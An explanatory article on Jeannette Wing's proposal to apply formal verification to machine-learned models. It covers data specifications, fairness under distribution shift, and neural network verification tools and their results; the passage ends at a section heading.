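# Jeannette Wing's agenda for trustworthy AI through formal methods

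## What did Wing propose, and where did the proposal come from?

Formal methods are techniques for describing computer systems in mathematical language and proving things about them. In February 2020, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing asked the researchers who develop these techniques to apply them to AI (*Trustworthy AI*, Wing 2020). She later expanded the appeal for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals (Wing 2021). Her central proposal concerns machine-learned models, such as neural networks, which get their behavior from training data instead of from a programmer's instructions. A proof about such a model is of little use without a statement of what data the model will have to work on. Wing therefore proposes including the assumptions about data in the verification task, written as D, M ⊨ P (given the data specification D, the model M has the property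 P), and having researchers check those assumptions too.

Wing was responding to AI failures that were well known by 2020. Graffiti on a stop sign can make an image classifier miss the sign. A little noise added to a picture of a harmless skin lesion can make a classifier label it malignant. Researchers and journalists had also found bias in tools that score defendants for US courts and tools that screen job applicants.

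### Proofs, tests and counterexamples

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case covered, or finding a case where it fails. The standard shorthand is M ⊨ P ("M satisfies P"), where M is the program, or a simplified model of it, and P is the property.

Wing's example is a program that runs several processes at once (a concurrent program) and coordinates them with locks. Only one process can hold a given lock at a time, so any other process that needs it has to wait. P is the property "deadlock free", which means that the program never reaches a state in which processes wait for each other forever.

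The smallest case has two processes and two locks. Process 1 takes lock A and then lock B, while process 2 takes B and then A. Usually nothing goes wrong, because one process is done with both locks before the other starts. But suppose process 1 takes A and process 2 takes B before either takes its second lock. Each then waits for the lock the other holds, and neither ever releases the one it has. This sequence of steps is a counterexample, and it points to a repair, which is to have both processes take A first. Whichever process gets B then already has A, so it has both locks and will finish. This short argument proves that the two processes can never end up waiting for each other, whatever the timing.

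A test shows only what a program does in the runs the tester tries. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so a tester who tries a thousand of them leaves the rest unchecked. Wing points out that complete testing is impossible for very large or infinite sets of states. Real programs are also too big for proofs by hand, so engineers use software: model checkers, which explore the states a system can reach; theorem provers, which build or check proofs; and SMT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula about things like numbers can be true.

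The proof about the two locks covers only two processes. If a third program on the same machine takes B first and then A, deadlock is possible again. Verifiers deal with this by stating their assumptions about the surroundings separately, as the environment E. The task is then to show E, M ⊨ P, meaning that M has the property P given E. For one process, E might be another process that interacts with it. For the software that runs a piece of hardware, E might be a model of the operating system. For a control system, it might be a model of whatever the system controls. The assumptions in E may still be false, but writing them down lets an engineer see what the proof depends on.

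### From trustworthy computing to SLAM

The word "trustworthy" came to AI from computer security, and Wing was present for much of its earlier history. She begins that history with the National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a study that two US defense agencies had requested. A committee led by Fred Schneider of Cornell University described a trustworthy networked system as one that does what is required, despite disruptions, human error and attacks, and does nothing else. The committee wanted more support for formal methods, which it saw as a complement to testing because they are good at finding errors in situations that testers are unlikely to reach. Wing, then at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the study's reviewers. According to Harvard University's synopsis of the study, deductive methods were then practical only for certain small systems or specific properties.

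Funding followed from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports much of US academic research. It started the programs Trusted Computing in 2001, Cyber Trust in 2004, Trustworthy Computing in 2007 and Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace in 2011. Wing led the foundation's computer science directorate from 2007 to 2010 and promoted trustworthy computing there and with other federal agencies.

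In industry, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in a January 2002 memo that "Trustworthy Computing" was the company's highest priority, and that they should choose security when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues. Microsoft's published version of the memo lists three key aspects: availability, security and privacy. Wing traces the better-known four "pillars" (security, privacy, reliability and business integrity) to an internal white paper. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalls that the executive Craig Mundie came up with the pillars, and he gives the fourth as "business practices".

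Wing spent a sabbatical at Microsoft Research in 2002 and 2003. She worked with Howard and others to measure the "attack surface" (roughly, the openings available to an attacker) of different versions of Windows. Her host, Jim Larus, had founded the group that produced SLAM, the project that seems to have impressed her most.

SLAM dealt with device drivers, the programs that connect hardware such as printers and disks to Windows. Most drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a bad one can crash the whole machine. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85% of system crashes in Windows XP to driver bugs. The project fits the pattern E, M ⊨ P closely. M is the driver's source code, P is a rule about how drivers must use the functions Windows provides, and E is a model of the Windows kernel.

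In *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) describe the method as a loop. The tool first replaces the driver with a simplified program whose variables can only be true or false, each recording whether a condition such as "x is less than 5" holds. It then searches the simplified program for a path that breaks the rule. If there is no such path, the driver obeys the rule, because the simplified program keeps every behavior of the original. If there is one, the tool checks whether the real driver could follow it. If so, the path is a potential bug. If not, the tool tracks more conditions to rule out the false path and searches again.

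SLAM found its first bug in March 2001, about a year into the work. It was a known bug in a floppy disk driver, which a Windows manager had set as a test. Wing's sabbatical coincided with the harder part, turning the prototype into a product. By the autumn of 2002, the prototype had run on only about twenty drivers, and the new developers kept finding flaws in it. A year later, at a conference for driver developers, almost everyone who tried the tool on their own code found at least one bug.

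Wing calls SLAM the first industry-scale project to show that formal methods work for software; hardware makers already relied on them. The tool's later history supports her on its practical value. SLAM's engine ran inside Microsoft's driver checker for about a decade, until the successor described in *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* (2014) replaced it with Windows 8.1. But drivers suited the method unusually well. Ball and colleagues note that drivers are fairly small, usually under 100,000 lines of code, and that most of the rules depend very little on data. One set of rules also serves many drivers, which spreads the effort of writing it. A neural network's behavior comes almost entirely from data, so SLAM, though good evidence that proof can scale to industrial code, is much weaker evidence that it can scale to learned models.

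### Thirteen properties

By Wing's account, two decades of research had given "trustworthy" six overlapping meanings for ordinary computing. She adds seven for AI.

| Property | In a few words | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system does the right thing | All computing |
| Safety | It does no harm | All computing |
| Security | It resists attack | All computing |
| Privacy | It protects people's identities and data | All computing |
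| Availability | It is up when people need it | All computing |
| Usability | People can use it easily | All computing |
| Accuracy | It does well on data it has not seen before | Added for AI |
| Robustness | Its output is not unduly sensitive to changes in the input | Added for AI |
| Fairness | Its outcomes are unbiased | Added for AI |
| Accountability | Someone or something is responsible for the outcome | Added for AI |
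| Transparency | An outsider can see how the outcome came about | Added for AI |
| Interpretability or explainability | A person can understand the reasons for the outcome | Added for AI |
| Ethics | People collect the data and use the results ethically | Added for AI |

Wing's list is open-ended, and she credits the research community around fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning for inspiring it. She also expects trade-offs among the properties. Machine learning researchers treat accuracy as the gold standard, but an organization might accept a less accurate model to get a fairer one.

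Some of these words cover several properties that cannot all hold at once. Fairness is the clearest case, and Wing's 2019 slides, *Trustworthy AI*, illustrate it with COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that such scoring mistakenly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. ProPublica's standard was that average scores should be the same for every race among people who do not reoffend, and likewise among people who do. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.

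Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that no score can meet both of these standards of fairness unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. For example, suppose a tool is calibrated so that, in both groups, 60% of the people it labels "high risk" reoffend and 20% of those it labels "low risk" do. In a group of 100 people of whom 50 reoffend, the tool must label 75 people high risk, and 30 of them do not reoffend. In a group of 100 of whom 30 reoffend, it must label 25 people high risk, and 10 of them do not reoffend. So the tool wrongly flags 30 of the 50 people who do not reoffend in the first group (60%) and 10 of the 70 in the second (14%). Someone has to choose between the two standards before any proof begins, because P must be one definite statement.

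Wing concedes that other properties, such as transparency and ethics, have no formal definition yet and may never get one. Researchers can verify only the properties they manage to formalize, which is one reason she presents formal methods as one approach among several. The others include testing, simulation, run-time monitoring (watching a system while it operates), threat modeling, vulnerability analysis, and the equivalent of design and code reviews for both code and data. She wants researchers to combine them. The first technical example in the 2019 slides is a testing tool, DeepXplore, by a team that included her Columbia University colleagues Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana. It searches for inputs on which similar neural networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one driving example, darkening the picture of the road was enough to cause an accident.

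### From a talk to an article

Wing gave that talk on September 25, 2019, at a meeting in Washington called Formal Methods at Scale. She still used the older notation, E, M ⊨ P, where E stood for the process or distribution that generates the model's inputs. But she was already telling the audience that modeling E takes as much work as building M.

Five weeks later, from October 30 to November 1, Columbia's Data Science Institute, which Wing directed, held its first Symposium on Trustworthy AI, sponsored by the bank Capital One. Researchers in formal methods, security and privacy, fairness, and machine learning attended, and speakers from industry gave what Wing calls a "reality check". Participants named specification and verification as a research challenge, along with systems that are correct by construction (built to guarantee a property instead of being checked for it afterwards). The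 agenda was already broader than proof, since they also listed new kinds of attack, auditing, the removal of bias from data and algorithms, and the effects of AI on people and society.

In the preprint of February 14, 2020, Wing represented data with its own letter, D. She credits four Columbia colleagues (Suman Jana, Daniel Hsu, Roxana Geambasu and Shipra Agrawal) with helping her see how AI changes the task of verification. The magazine version, published in October 2021, keeps the argument and most of the wording, and the additions mainly connect the proposal to work that others had already begun.

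In the preprint, Wing had asked whether engineers could achieve correctness by construction by imposing a property as a constraint during training. The 2021 version of *Trustworthy AI* adds safe reinforcement learning as a related approach. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward. In safe reinforcement learning, designers build safety into the goal the system optimizes or limit what it may try while it explores.

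The article also surveys existing tools. VerifAI uses simulation to look for situations in which a vehicle with a learned component fails. ReluVal and Neurify calculate bounds on a neural network's outputs over a range of inputs, and a case study uses Verisig to examine the neural controller of a small racing car. FairSquare checks fairness, and LightDP checks differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a program's output can reveal about any one person. Wing observes that each project handles only one trust property and that scaling their techniques to industrial systems remains a challenge.

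Her third addition addresses the first of those problems. She calls for a common logical framework in which researchers could specify the different trust properties. Her precedent is temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. It can express both "nothing bad happens" properties, such as freedom from deadlock, and "something good eventually happens" properties, such as every waiting process eventually getting its lock.

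## How does verifying a learned model differ from verifying a program?

In the formula D, M ⊨ P, M is the learned model, for example a neural network that labels images. P is a trust property such as fairness or robustness. For a program, P is usually a yes-or-no statement about the states the program can reach. For a learned model, it is often a statement about real numbers or probabilities, such as "the tool shortlists men and women at rates that differ by at most 0.05". In her 2024 slides, *Trustworthy AI*, Wing describes D as a model of the data, such as the random process or distribution that generates M's inputs. The symbol ⊨ stands for the method of proof. Wing suggests probabilistic logics and interval analysis, which calculates bounds on a model's outputs from bounds on its inputs.

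Wing keeps E for proofs about whole systems. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a self-driving car is safe given a description of the traffic, roads and pedestrians around it. In that proof, M is the car and E is the description. Wing uses D for proofs about the car's vision model on its own.

### Where the uncertainty is

Wing names two differences from verifying an ordinary program. First, learned models are "inherently probabilistic", so verifiers have to reason about probabilities. The second difference, which she thinks may matter more, is the role of data.

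The labels on the edges of a deep neural network are weights, which can be any real numbers. Wing mistakenly calls them probabilities in both versions of the article. Her 2022 slides include a small network with weights of 2, 3, −1 and 5 in its first layer. One unit computes 2p + 3q from two pixel values, p and q, so if p is between 4 and 6 and q is between 1 and 5, the result is between 11 and 27. Nothing in that calculation is random, and a trained classifier usually gives the same image the same label every time. Many classifiers also output scores that people read as probabilities, but those scores don't change between runs either.

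D is still needed after this correction, because the uncertainty is in the inputs. Even if a hiring tool treats every application predictably, nobody can say what fraction of women it will shortlist without knowing who will apply. Accuracy depends on the inputs in the same way. Robustness depends less on D, at least for a single picture, because proving that no small change to the picture will alter its label requires only a range of pixel values. But a claim that the label is stable for 99% of the pictures a car's camera will capture depends on the distribution of those pictures.

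Wing writes that a deep network is, roughly speaking, a tangle of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. Training can also involve chance, so a second run may produce a different network, which a proof about the first does not cover. Verifiers therefore need tools that can handle machine-generated code, real numbers, non-linear functions and probability distributions. She recommends starting with the logics that engineers already use for computers that control physical equipment.

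### The research questions

Wing sorts her questions about data into three groups. The first covers the available data, which engineers use for training and testing. More data generally makes a model more accurate, but Wing asks whether it also makes the model fairer or more robust. She also asks how much data is enough for a given property, what engineers should collect if the property fails, and how they should split the data into a training set and a test set. The split can matter a great deal for fairness. If only 20 members of a minority end up in the test set, one different decision changes that group's measured rate by five percentage points. Engineers who want several properties at once, or who would trade one for another, might need a different split.

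The next group concerns unseen data, which the model will receive only after deployment. A mean and variance are enough to specify a normal distribution, and probabilistic programming languages such as Stan can express more complicated statistical models. But many large real-world datasets fit no common model, or need thousands of parameters. Wing also asks how the specification of unseen data should relate to the training data, and why anyone should trust that specification.

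Her last group of questions is about verification itself. She asks what an engineer should check to find out whether a dataset is fair, how a proof can use D, and how existing techniques can work on distributions instead of single inputs. She also asks what the equivalent of a counterexample is, and whether engineers who find one should fix the model, change the property or collect new data. In a June 2025 lecture, Wing still presented many of these questions as open.

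### Which distributions should the proof cover?

Properties of programs usually begin with "for all", as in "for all integers x, the program returns a positive number." Wing asks what "for all" should range over for a learned model.

Verifying a model for a single data distribution is not enough, because the world changes. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that predicts people's incomes. If it were trained on data for US states from 2014 and reused on data from 2018, it could become both less accurate and less fair. Requiring a property to hold for every possible distribution would be too strict, because nobody builds a model to work on data that could never occur. Wing instead proposes requiring it for every distribution D in a class C. She leaves open how to define C, and notes in her slides that the definition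 may depend on the property. For the robustness of an image classifier, C could cover every change to the pixels below a certain size, or more meaningful changes such as rotating or darkening the picture. For fairness, C should contain populations "similar" to the one in the training data. Wing's example is a recruiting tool, which should ideally be fair to any future population of applicants.

Suppose such a tool shortlists every senior applicant and no junior ones, and that half the applicants in each of two groups are senior. The tool shortlists 50% of each group, so the demographic parity gap (the difference between the groups' shortlisting rates) is 0.

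Now let C contain every applicant pool in which each group's senior share is within 10 percentage points of 50%. In the worst case, one group is 60% senior and the other 40%, so the gap is 0.20. If P is "the gap is at most 0.05", P fails. The counterexample is a distribution, not an individual applicant, because the tool treats all seniors alike and all juniors alike. If "for all" covers every possible distribution, the gap can reach 1, when one group is entirely senior and the other entirely junior.

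How could the company repair the tool? Let it shortlist seniors with probability s and juniors with a lower probability j. If a fraction a of a group is senior, the tool shortlists a fraction

sa + j(1 − a) = j + (s − j)a

of that group. Two groups with senior shares a and b therefore differ by (s − j)(a − b), taking a as the larger share. Within C, a − b is at most 0.2, so the worst gap is 0.2(s − j), and P holds only if s − j is at most 0.25. That makes the tool much less selective. From 80 seniors and 80 juniors, the original tool shortlists the 80 seniors. A repaired tool with s = 5/8 and j = 3/8 also shortlists 80 people, but 30 of them are juniors.

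The company could instead amend P to allow a gap of 0.20. It could also examine past applications and, if the senior shares never move by more than 2.5 points, narrow C to match. The original tool would then pass, because the shares could differ by at most five points.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, a 2026 paper, shows more generally that, except in degenerate cases, no non-trivial classifier can keep exact demographic parity when the proportion of people in each group with the outcome it tries to predict changes. In the hiring example, exact parity at both 50/50 and 60/40 would require s = j, so the tool would have to ignore seniority. It can prefer seniors only because of the 0.05 tolerance. The paper also proves that a classifier that meets equalized odds, a standard that compares people with the same true outcome, still meets it after this kind of change.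 If seniority is the outcome that matters, the original tool meets that standard for every pool in C, because seniors have the same chance in both groups, and so do juniors. The choice of P can therefore matter as much as the choice of C.

### Why trust D?

Wing sees a circularity in her proposal, because the assumptions about unseen data in D may be the same ones that went into building M. If a company trains its tool on the premise that next year's applicants will resemble last year's, and then writes that premise into D, the proof will be wrong if the premise is false. She points out that E has the same weakness. She suggests either checking D separately with statistical tools or starting with a specification simple enough for people to inspect and refining it step by step.

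Confirming a whole distribution by statistical checking can require impractically many examples. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) considers the simple assumption that n yes-or-no attributes are uniformly distributed. Telling that distribution from one at distance ε takes on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² examples, where distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. With 100 attributes, 2^(n/2) alone is about a quadrillion. If the assumption is instead that the data are normally distributed, no finite number of examples is enough.

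Rubinfeld and Vasilyan avoid this by testing only what a particular guarantee needs. For models that compare a weighted sum of attributes with a threshold, they need only check certain averages in the data against those of a normal distribution. For some other families of models, they prove that any such test takes time exponential in the number of attributes, even when learning alone is much faster. The hiring example is an easy case because the proof depends on only two numbers. About 400 applicants from each group are enough to estimate that group's senior share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

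But data on last year's applicants cannot show who will apply next year. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) wait until some of the new data is available. Their learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled examples from the setting where the model will be used. It then returns either no model or one whose error on the new data is, with high probability, below a stated bound. This bound requires no assumptions about the distribution of the new inputs. The learner must usually return a model when the new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones, which prevents it from meeting the guarantee by never returning one.

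This removes much of the circularity, though only for accuracy and only once deployment data exist. The guarantee also weakens if no single model in the family fits both the old and the new data, a weakening that Klivans and colleagues prove is unavoidable. Their efficient algorithms cover simple models such as decision trees. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to some neural networks.

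Wing models her other answer, refinement, on the kind of loop that SLAM used for device drivers. SLAM could check each suspicious path against the driver's code, but there is no such code for D. A recruiter who sees the 60/40 counterexample can judge whether such a pool is realistic and narrow C if it isn't. Refinement can therefore correct a specification that is too broad, but it won't reveal one that is too narrow. Suppose C leaves out a pool that will really occur, with senior shares of 70% and 40%. The repaired tool would have a gap of 0.075 there, which breaks the limit, yet the loop would never produce that pool as a counterexample and the proof would succeed.

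Some researchers state D as bounds and accept that the bounds are assumptions. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes Shifty, a method by Giguere and colleagues that takes the future proportions of demographic groups as known, either exactly or within intervals. It trains a model on one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate how unfair the model could be after deployment. It returns the model only if the model passes with high confidence. Under strict limits, it fairly often returns nothing. In the experiments of *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty found no solution for up to five of ten random seeds at some settings.

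### Fairness on reweighted data

Wing herself worked on one version of C. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (Mandal, Deng and colleagues, 2020), which she wrote with four Columbia colleagues, presents a way to train classifiers that stay fair when the population changes. The distributions in C are reweighted versions of the training data, in which each person gets a weight and the weights add up to 1. For example, giving more weight to senior applicants in one group simulates a pool with more of them.

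They show the need for this with the COMPAS data on US defendants. A classifier produced by an existing fairness method had a parity gap of at most 0.02 on the original data. On a reweighted version, the gap was at least 0.2, even though each individual feature had almost the same distribution as before.

Their objective is

min (over h in H_W) max (over w in W) ℓ(h, w)

where W is the set of weightings and ℓ(h, w) is the error of classifier h under weighting w. H_W contains only the classifiers whose unfairness stays within a limit ε under every weighting in W. So the aim is to find, among the classifiers that are always fair enough, the one with the smallest worst-case error.

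The algorithm treats this as a game between a learner and an adversary. Each round, the adversary moves weight toward people the current classifier gets wrong, and the learner looks for a classifier that does well on the new weights and is fair under all of them. That search is a second game, in which the adversary picks the weighting and pair of groups with the largest gap. The gap is a ratio of weighted sums, which is hard to maximize directly. Fixing each group's total weight turns the task into a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, so the algorithm tries a grid of possible totals. The learner then retrains with penalties that discourage the decisions behind the gap. Trained classifiers are usually deterministic, but the result here is a random mixture of the classifiers from different rounds.

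Mandal and colleagues prove that, for n training examples, on the order of n/ε² rounds of the inner game bring the gap to at most 2ε under every weighting. The proof assumes that the learner can solve each retraining problem, which is NP-hard in general, so they substituted logistic regression. They also ran the inner game for only 5 or 10 rounds, whereas n/ε² is several hundred thousand for datasets of this size with ε at 0.05. The theorem therefore does not cover the classifiers they tested, though the experiments are evidence about how the method behaves.

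| Dataset | Size | Outcome to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,020 people | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | High rate of violent crime | Majority white or not |
| Law School | 1,823 students | Passing the bar exam | White or not |
| COMPAS | 2,000 defendants | Reoffending | Black or white |

They compared their classifier with ordinary logistic regression and three established fairness methods. One adjusts the data before training, one changes the training, and one corrects the decisions afterwards. For each classifier, they looked for the most damaging reweighting, keeping each group's total weight fixed and letting individual weights change by a limited percentage. A limit of 20% lets a group that is half senior become anything from 40% to 60% senior, which is exactly C in the hiring example. As the limit rose, their classifier's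 unfairness grew more slowly than the others' on most datasets. However, its accuracy on the original data dropped by at most 5% to 10%.

The theorem, unlike the experiments, allows every weighting. One weighting puts all of one group's weight on a person the model accepts and all of the other group's weight on a person it rejects. The gap is then 1, so the only models that can pass are those that give everyone nearly the same chance. Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with their own method in *On the Fairness Road*. When they removed the constraint that kept the weights from concentrating on a few people, training produced a model that made the same prediction for everyone. With the constraint in place, they trained neural networks on census data from 1994 and tested them on data from 2014 and 2015. Their networks balanced accuracy and fairness better than the other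 methods in the comparison. The comparison did not include Mandal and colleagues' algorithm, so it doesn't show how well that algorithm would perform after two decades of real change.

Reweighting also cannot add kinds of people who are missing from the training data. Mandal and colleagues suggested trying other classes of distributions, including those within a set Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's attributes would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) use that class in *From Fragile to Certified*. They calculate the worst unfairness within the distance and give conditions under which a finite sample is enough to certify it. They also prove that some non-constant classifier can meet any positive fairness tolerance. But they assume that group membership and true outcomes are recorded correctly and do not change, so the share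 of each group with each outcome stays fixed. Their C therefore leaves out changes in the proportion of qualified people, which make exact demographic parity hard to keep.

### Wing's further proposals

Wing wants specifications to take account of the model's task. A dented door should not change the output of a model that finds cars on the road, but it should change the output of a model that inspects new cars in a factory. So the two models need different definitions of robustness, even though both take images of cars.

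Mandal and colleagues' method makes fairness a constraint during training, which is an attempt at correctness by construction, another of Wing's goals. Her 2021 article also cites work by Thomas and colleagues on learning algorithms that check for undesirable behavior as they run, an approach Giguere and colleagues later built on. Her 2022 slides add an example for robustness, in which engineers put a layer of random noise into a classifier. The mathematics of differential privacy then guarantees that its predictions stay the same under input changes up to a certain size.

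Wing would borrow model criticism from statistics, a set of methods for finding where a statistical model fails. In predictive checking, for example, an analyst generates artificial data from a model and looks for differences from real data. She sees model criticism as a complement to proofs about M and, more importantly, as a way to test D. A company could generate applicant pools from its D and compare them with the pools from the past ten years.

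The common logic she calls for would have to express properties as different as that no small change to an image alters its label, that two groups' rates stay close across a class of distributions, and that a program's output reveals little about any one person. It would be most useful if it also supported compositional reasoning, in which verifiers prove properties of the parts of a system and combine them into a proof about the whole. Wing asks which properties allow this. The question is hard because a property such as demographic parity can hold for each part and fail for the whole. Suppose a company considers only applicants who pass both a résumé filter and a skills test, and each would pass 50 of the 100 applicants in either group. In one group the same 50 people pass both, while in the other, everyone who passes the filter fails the test. Each stage has a parity gap of 0 when judged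 on all the applicants, but the company hires from 50 people in one group and from nobody in the other.

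## Which of Wing's questions have since been answered?

The tools Wing surveyed in 2021 each handled one property and were hard to scale. Robustness tools have since become faster and cover more kinds of network. Researchers have also shown how a proof can use D, though mostly for models with only a few inputs. They have made the least progress on determining where a trustworthy D should come from.

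### Tighter bounds for robustness

Two of those tools, ReluVal and Neurify, build on interval analysis, which is fast but can be very imprecise. If x lies between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as if they could differ. The true answer is always 0. A symbolic bound keeps the formula as well as the limits, so the x's cancel.

Neural networks have the same problem. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. One hidden unit computes x₁ + 6x₂ and the other x₁ − 6x₂, and both replace negative results with 0. The output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum. Each unit can reach 14, so plain intervals allow an output as low as 1 − 2.8 = −1.8. But the units can't both reach 14 at once, because the first does so only when x₂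 = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1. When both are positive, x₂ cancels and they add up to 2x₁, which is at most 16. When one is 0, the sum is at most 14. The output therefore never falls below 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

Splitting the input range also helps. If a verifier cuts the range of x₂ in half and calculates plain intervals for each half, the lower bound rises from −1.8 to −1.2. Cutting the range into quarters raises the bound to −0.9, which proves that the output stays above −1.

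Branch and bound automates this. The verifier calculates bounds for a region, sets the region aside if the bounds prove or disprove the property, and otherwise splits it and tries again. Neurify splits on whether a hidden unit is positive, instead of on the inputs. The leading verifiers now rely on this idea, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025). But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units that could be either positive or zero.

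Developers have compared their verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Brix, Bak and colleagues report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that eight tools competed that year on 20 benchmarks. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines symbolic bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The organizers still call neural network verification an open problem. A typical task is to prove that a network gives one image the same label when its pixels change by up to a set amount, so solving a hundred such tasks gives results only for those hundred images and versions of them within that amount.

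The tool NNV came fifth in 2024. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version, which can also handle video, graph-structured data and small errors in a network's weights. The table shows some of its results with methods that are fast but sometimes fail to reach an answer.

| Networks | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
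| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance for crewless aircraft), property 3 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.9 s |
| Collins RUL (convolutional networks) | 62 | 10 | 47 | 5 | 0.3 s |
| OVAL21 (convolutional networks) | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 33 s |
| Four-frame videos of digits | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 36 s |

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and 300 hidden units each. Even so, NNV3's exact method hit the 15-minute time limit on 9 of the 20 cases for property 3. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that more specialized tools may do better on some of these benchmarks.

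Engineers often round a network's weights to save memory, but a proof about the original network does not cover the rounded one. NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their labels under errors about the size of 8-bit rounding in one layer of a digit classifier, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

NNV3 also checks some kinds of fairness, so it is not limited to one property, but it does not yet handle demographic parity.

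### How a proof can use D

Wing asked how a verifier could work with a distribution instead of single inputs. An algorithm by Boetius and colleagues is one answer. Suppose the distribution D describes the applicants to a company that shortlists people with a neural network. The verifier divides the possible applicants into boxes, such as "30 to 40 years old, with 5 to 10 years of experience", and calculates bounds on the network's output for each box. If the bounds show that everyone in a box would make the shortlist, the box's probability under D counts toward the shortlisting rate. If they show that nobody would, it counts toward the rejection rate. The remaining boxes are undecided.

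Suppose 45% of a group's probability lies in boxes where everyone makes the shortlist and 40% in boxes where nobody does. The group's shortlisting rate is then between 45% and 60%. The verifier next splits the undecided boxes with the most probability, because settling those narrows the range fastest. Once it has narrowed one group's rate to between 48% and 50% and the other's to between 46% and 49%, the gap is at most four percentage points. This proves that the gap is at most 0.05 without calculating either rate exactly.

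FairSquare, the fairness tool in Wing's survey, also uses boxes, but it refines them with an SMT solver, which is slower. On the problems in FairSquare's own benchmark that both tools solved, the new algorithm took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44. The new algorithm also solved four more problems within the 15-minute limit. However, the networks in this benchmark have only two or three inputs and one or two hidden units.

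Boetius and colleagues therefore built a harder test from US census data, with networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For D, they fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables such as age, education and working hours depend on each other. They then checked whether the networks satisfied demographic parity between men and women. With up to seven inputs and ten hidden units, the verifier finished in under 30 minutes. With eight inputs, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it did not finish within an hour.

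The number of hidden units mattered much less. With four inputs, networks of up to 10,000 units took about as long as small ones. But the larger networks were no better at the task, so they may have learned equally simple rules.

The same method can measure how often a network breaks a safety rule. For one ACAS Xu network, it narrowed the violation rate to between 0.17% and 2.92% in ten seconds, and to between 1.12% and 1.75% in an hour. Another tool had needed almost nine hours to calculate the exact figure, 1.43%. D was uniform in this experiment, so every combination of inputs was equally likely and the result is the share of the input space where the network breaks the rule. The rate in real flights could be very different.

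The method works only if a computer can calculate the probability that D assigns to any box. Bayesian networks and mixtures of common distributions meet this requirement, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of street photographs that would allow the calculation. The proofs also don't account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

### Several properties in one language

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, come close to the common framework that Wing called for. They write the model and the property as logical formulas and D as a weight function w, which gives more weight to likelier inputs. If I is a condition on the inputs and O is the property required of the output, then

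P(O given I) = WMI(I and O, w) / WMI(I, w)

where WMI, the weighted model integral, is the total weight of all the cases that satisfy a formula. In many neural networks, the output is a linear function of the inputs within each of a large number of regions. A solver can list the regions where the property holds and integrate w over each one. The same calculation works for decision trees, and for properties as different as group fairness, robustness to noise and agreement between two models.

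Their main example shows why several properties matter. They trained small networks on synthetic data to predict whether someone earns more than $35,000 from hours worked, years of experience and hourly wage. The networks reached 90% accuracy. In one version of the data, women had lower hourly wages. The network trained on that version never saw anyone's gender, but its demographic parity fell sharply as its accuracy rose. The network trained on unbiased data wrongly predicted a lower income for a higher wage in about 20% of the input space.

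This generality takes a lot of computing time. In further experiments, Morettin and colleagues tested a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. They checked whether a small random change to an input had less than a 10% chance of changing the prediction. For the largest change they tried, inputs that failed this test took an average of 84 minutes each. Splitting the problem into parts and stopping as soon as the answer was clear reduced this to 46 minutes. The method is hard to scale up because the number of regions grows quickly with the size of the network, and integrating over each region gets harder with every extra input.

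They also learned D from data, using a tree that estimates how common each kind of person is. This saves an engineer from writing D by hand, but it brings back the circularity Wing described, because the proof now depends on the accuracy of a second learned model.

### Can a trained model reveal its own assumptions?

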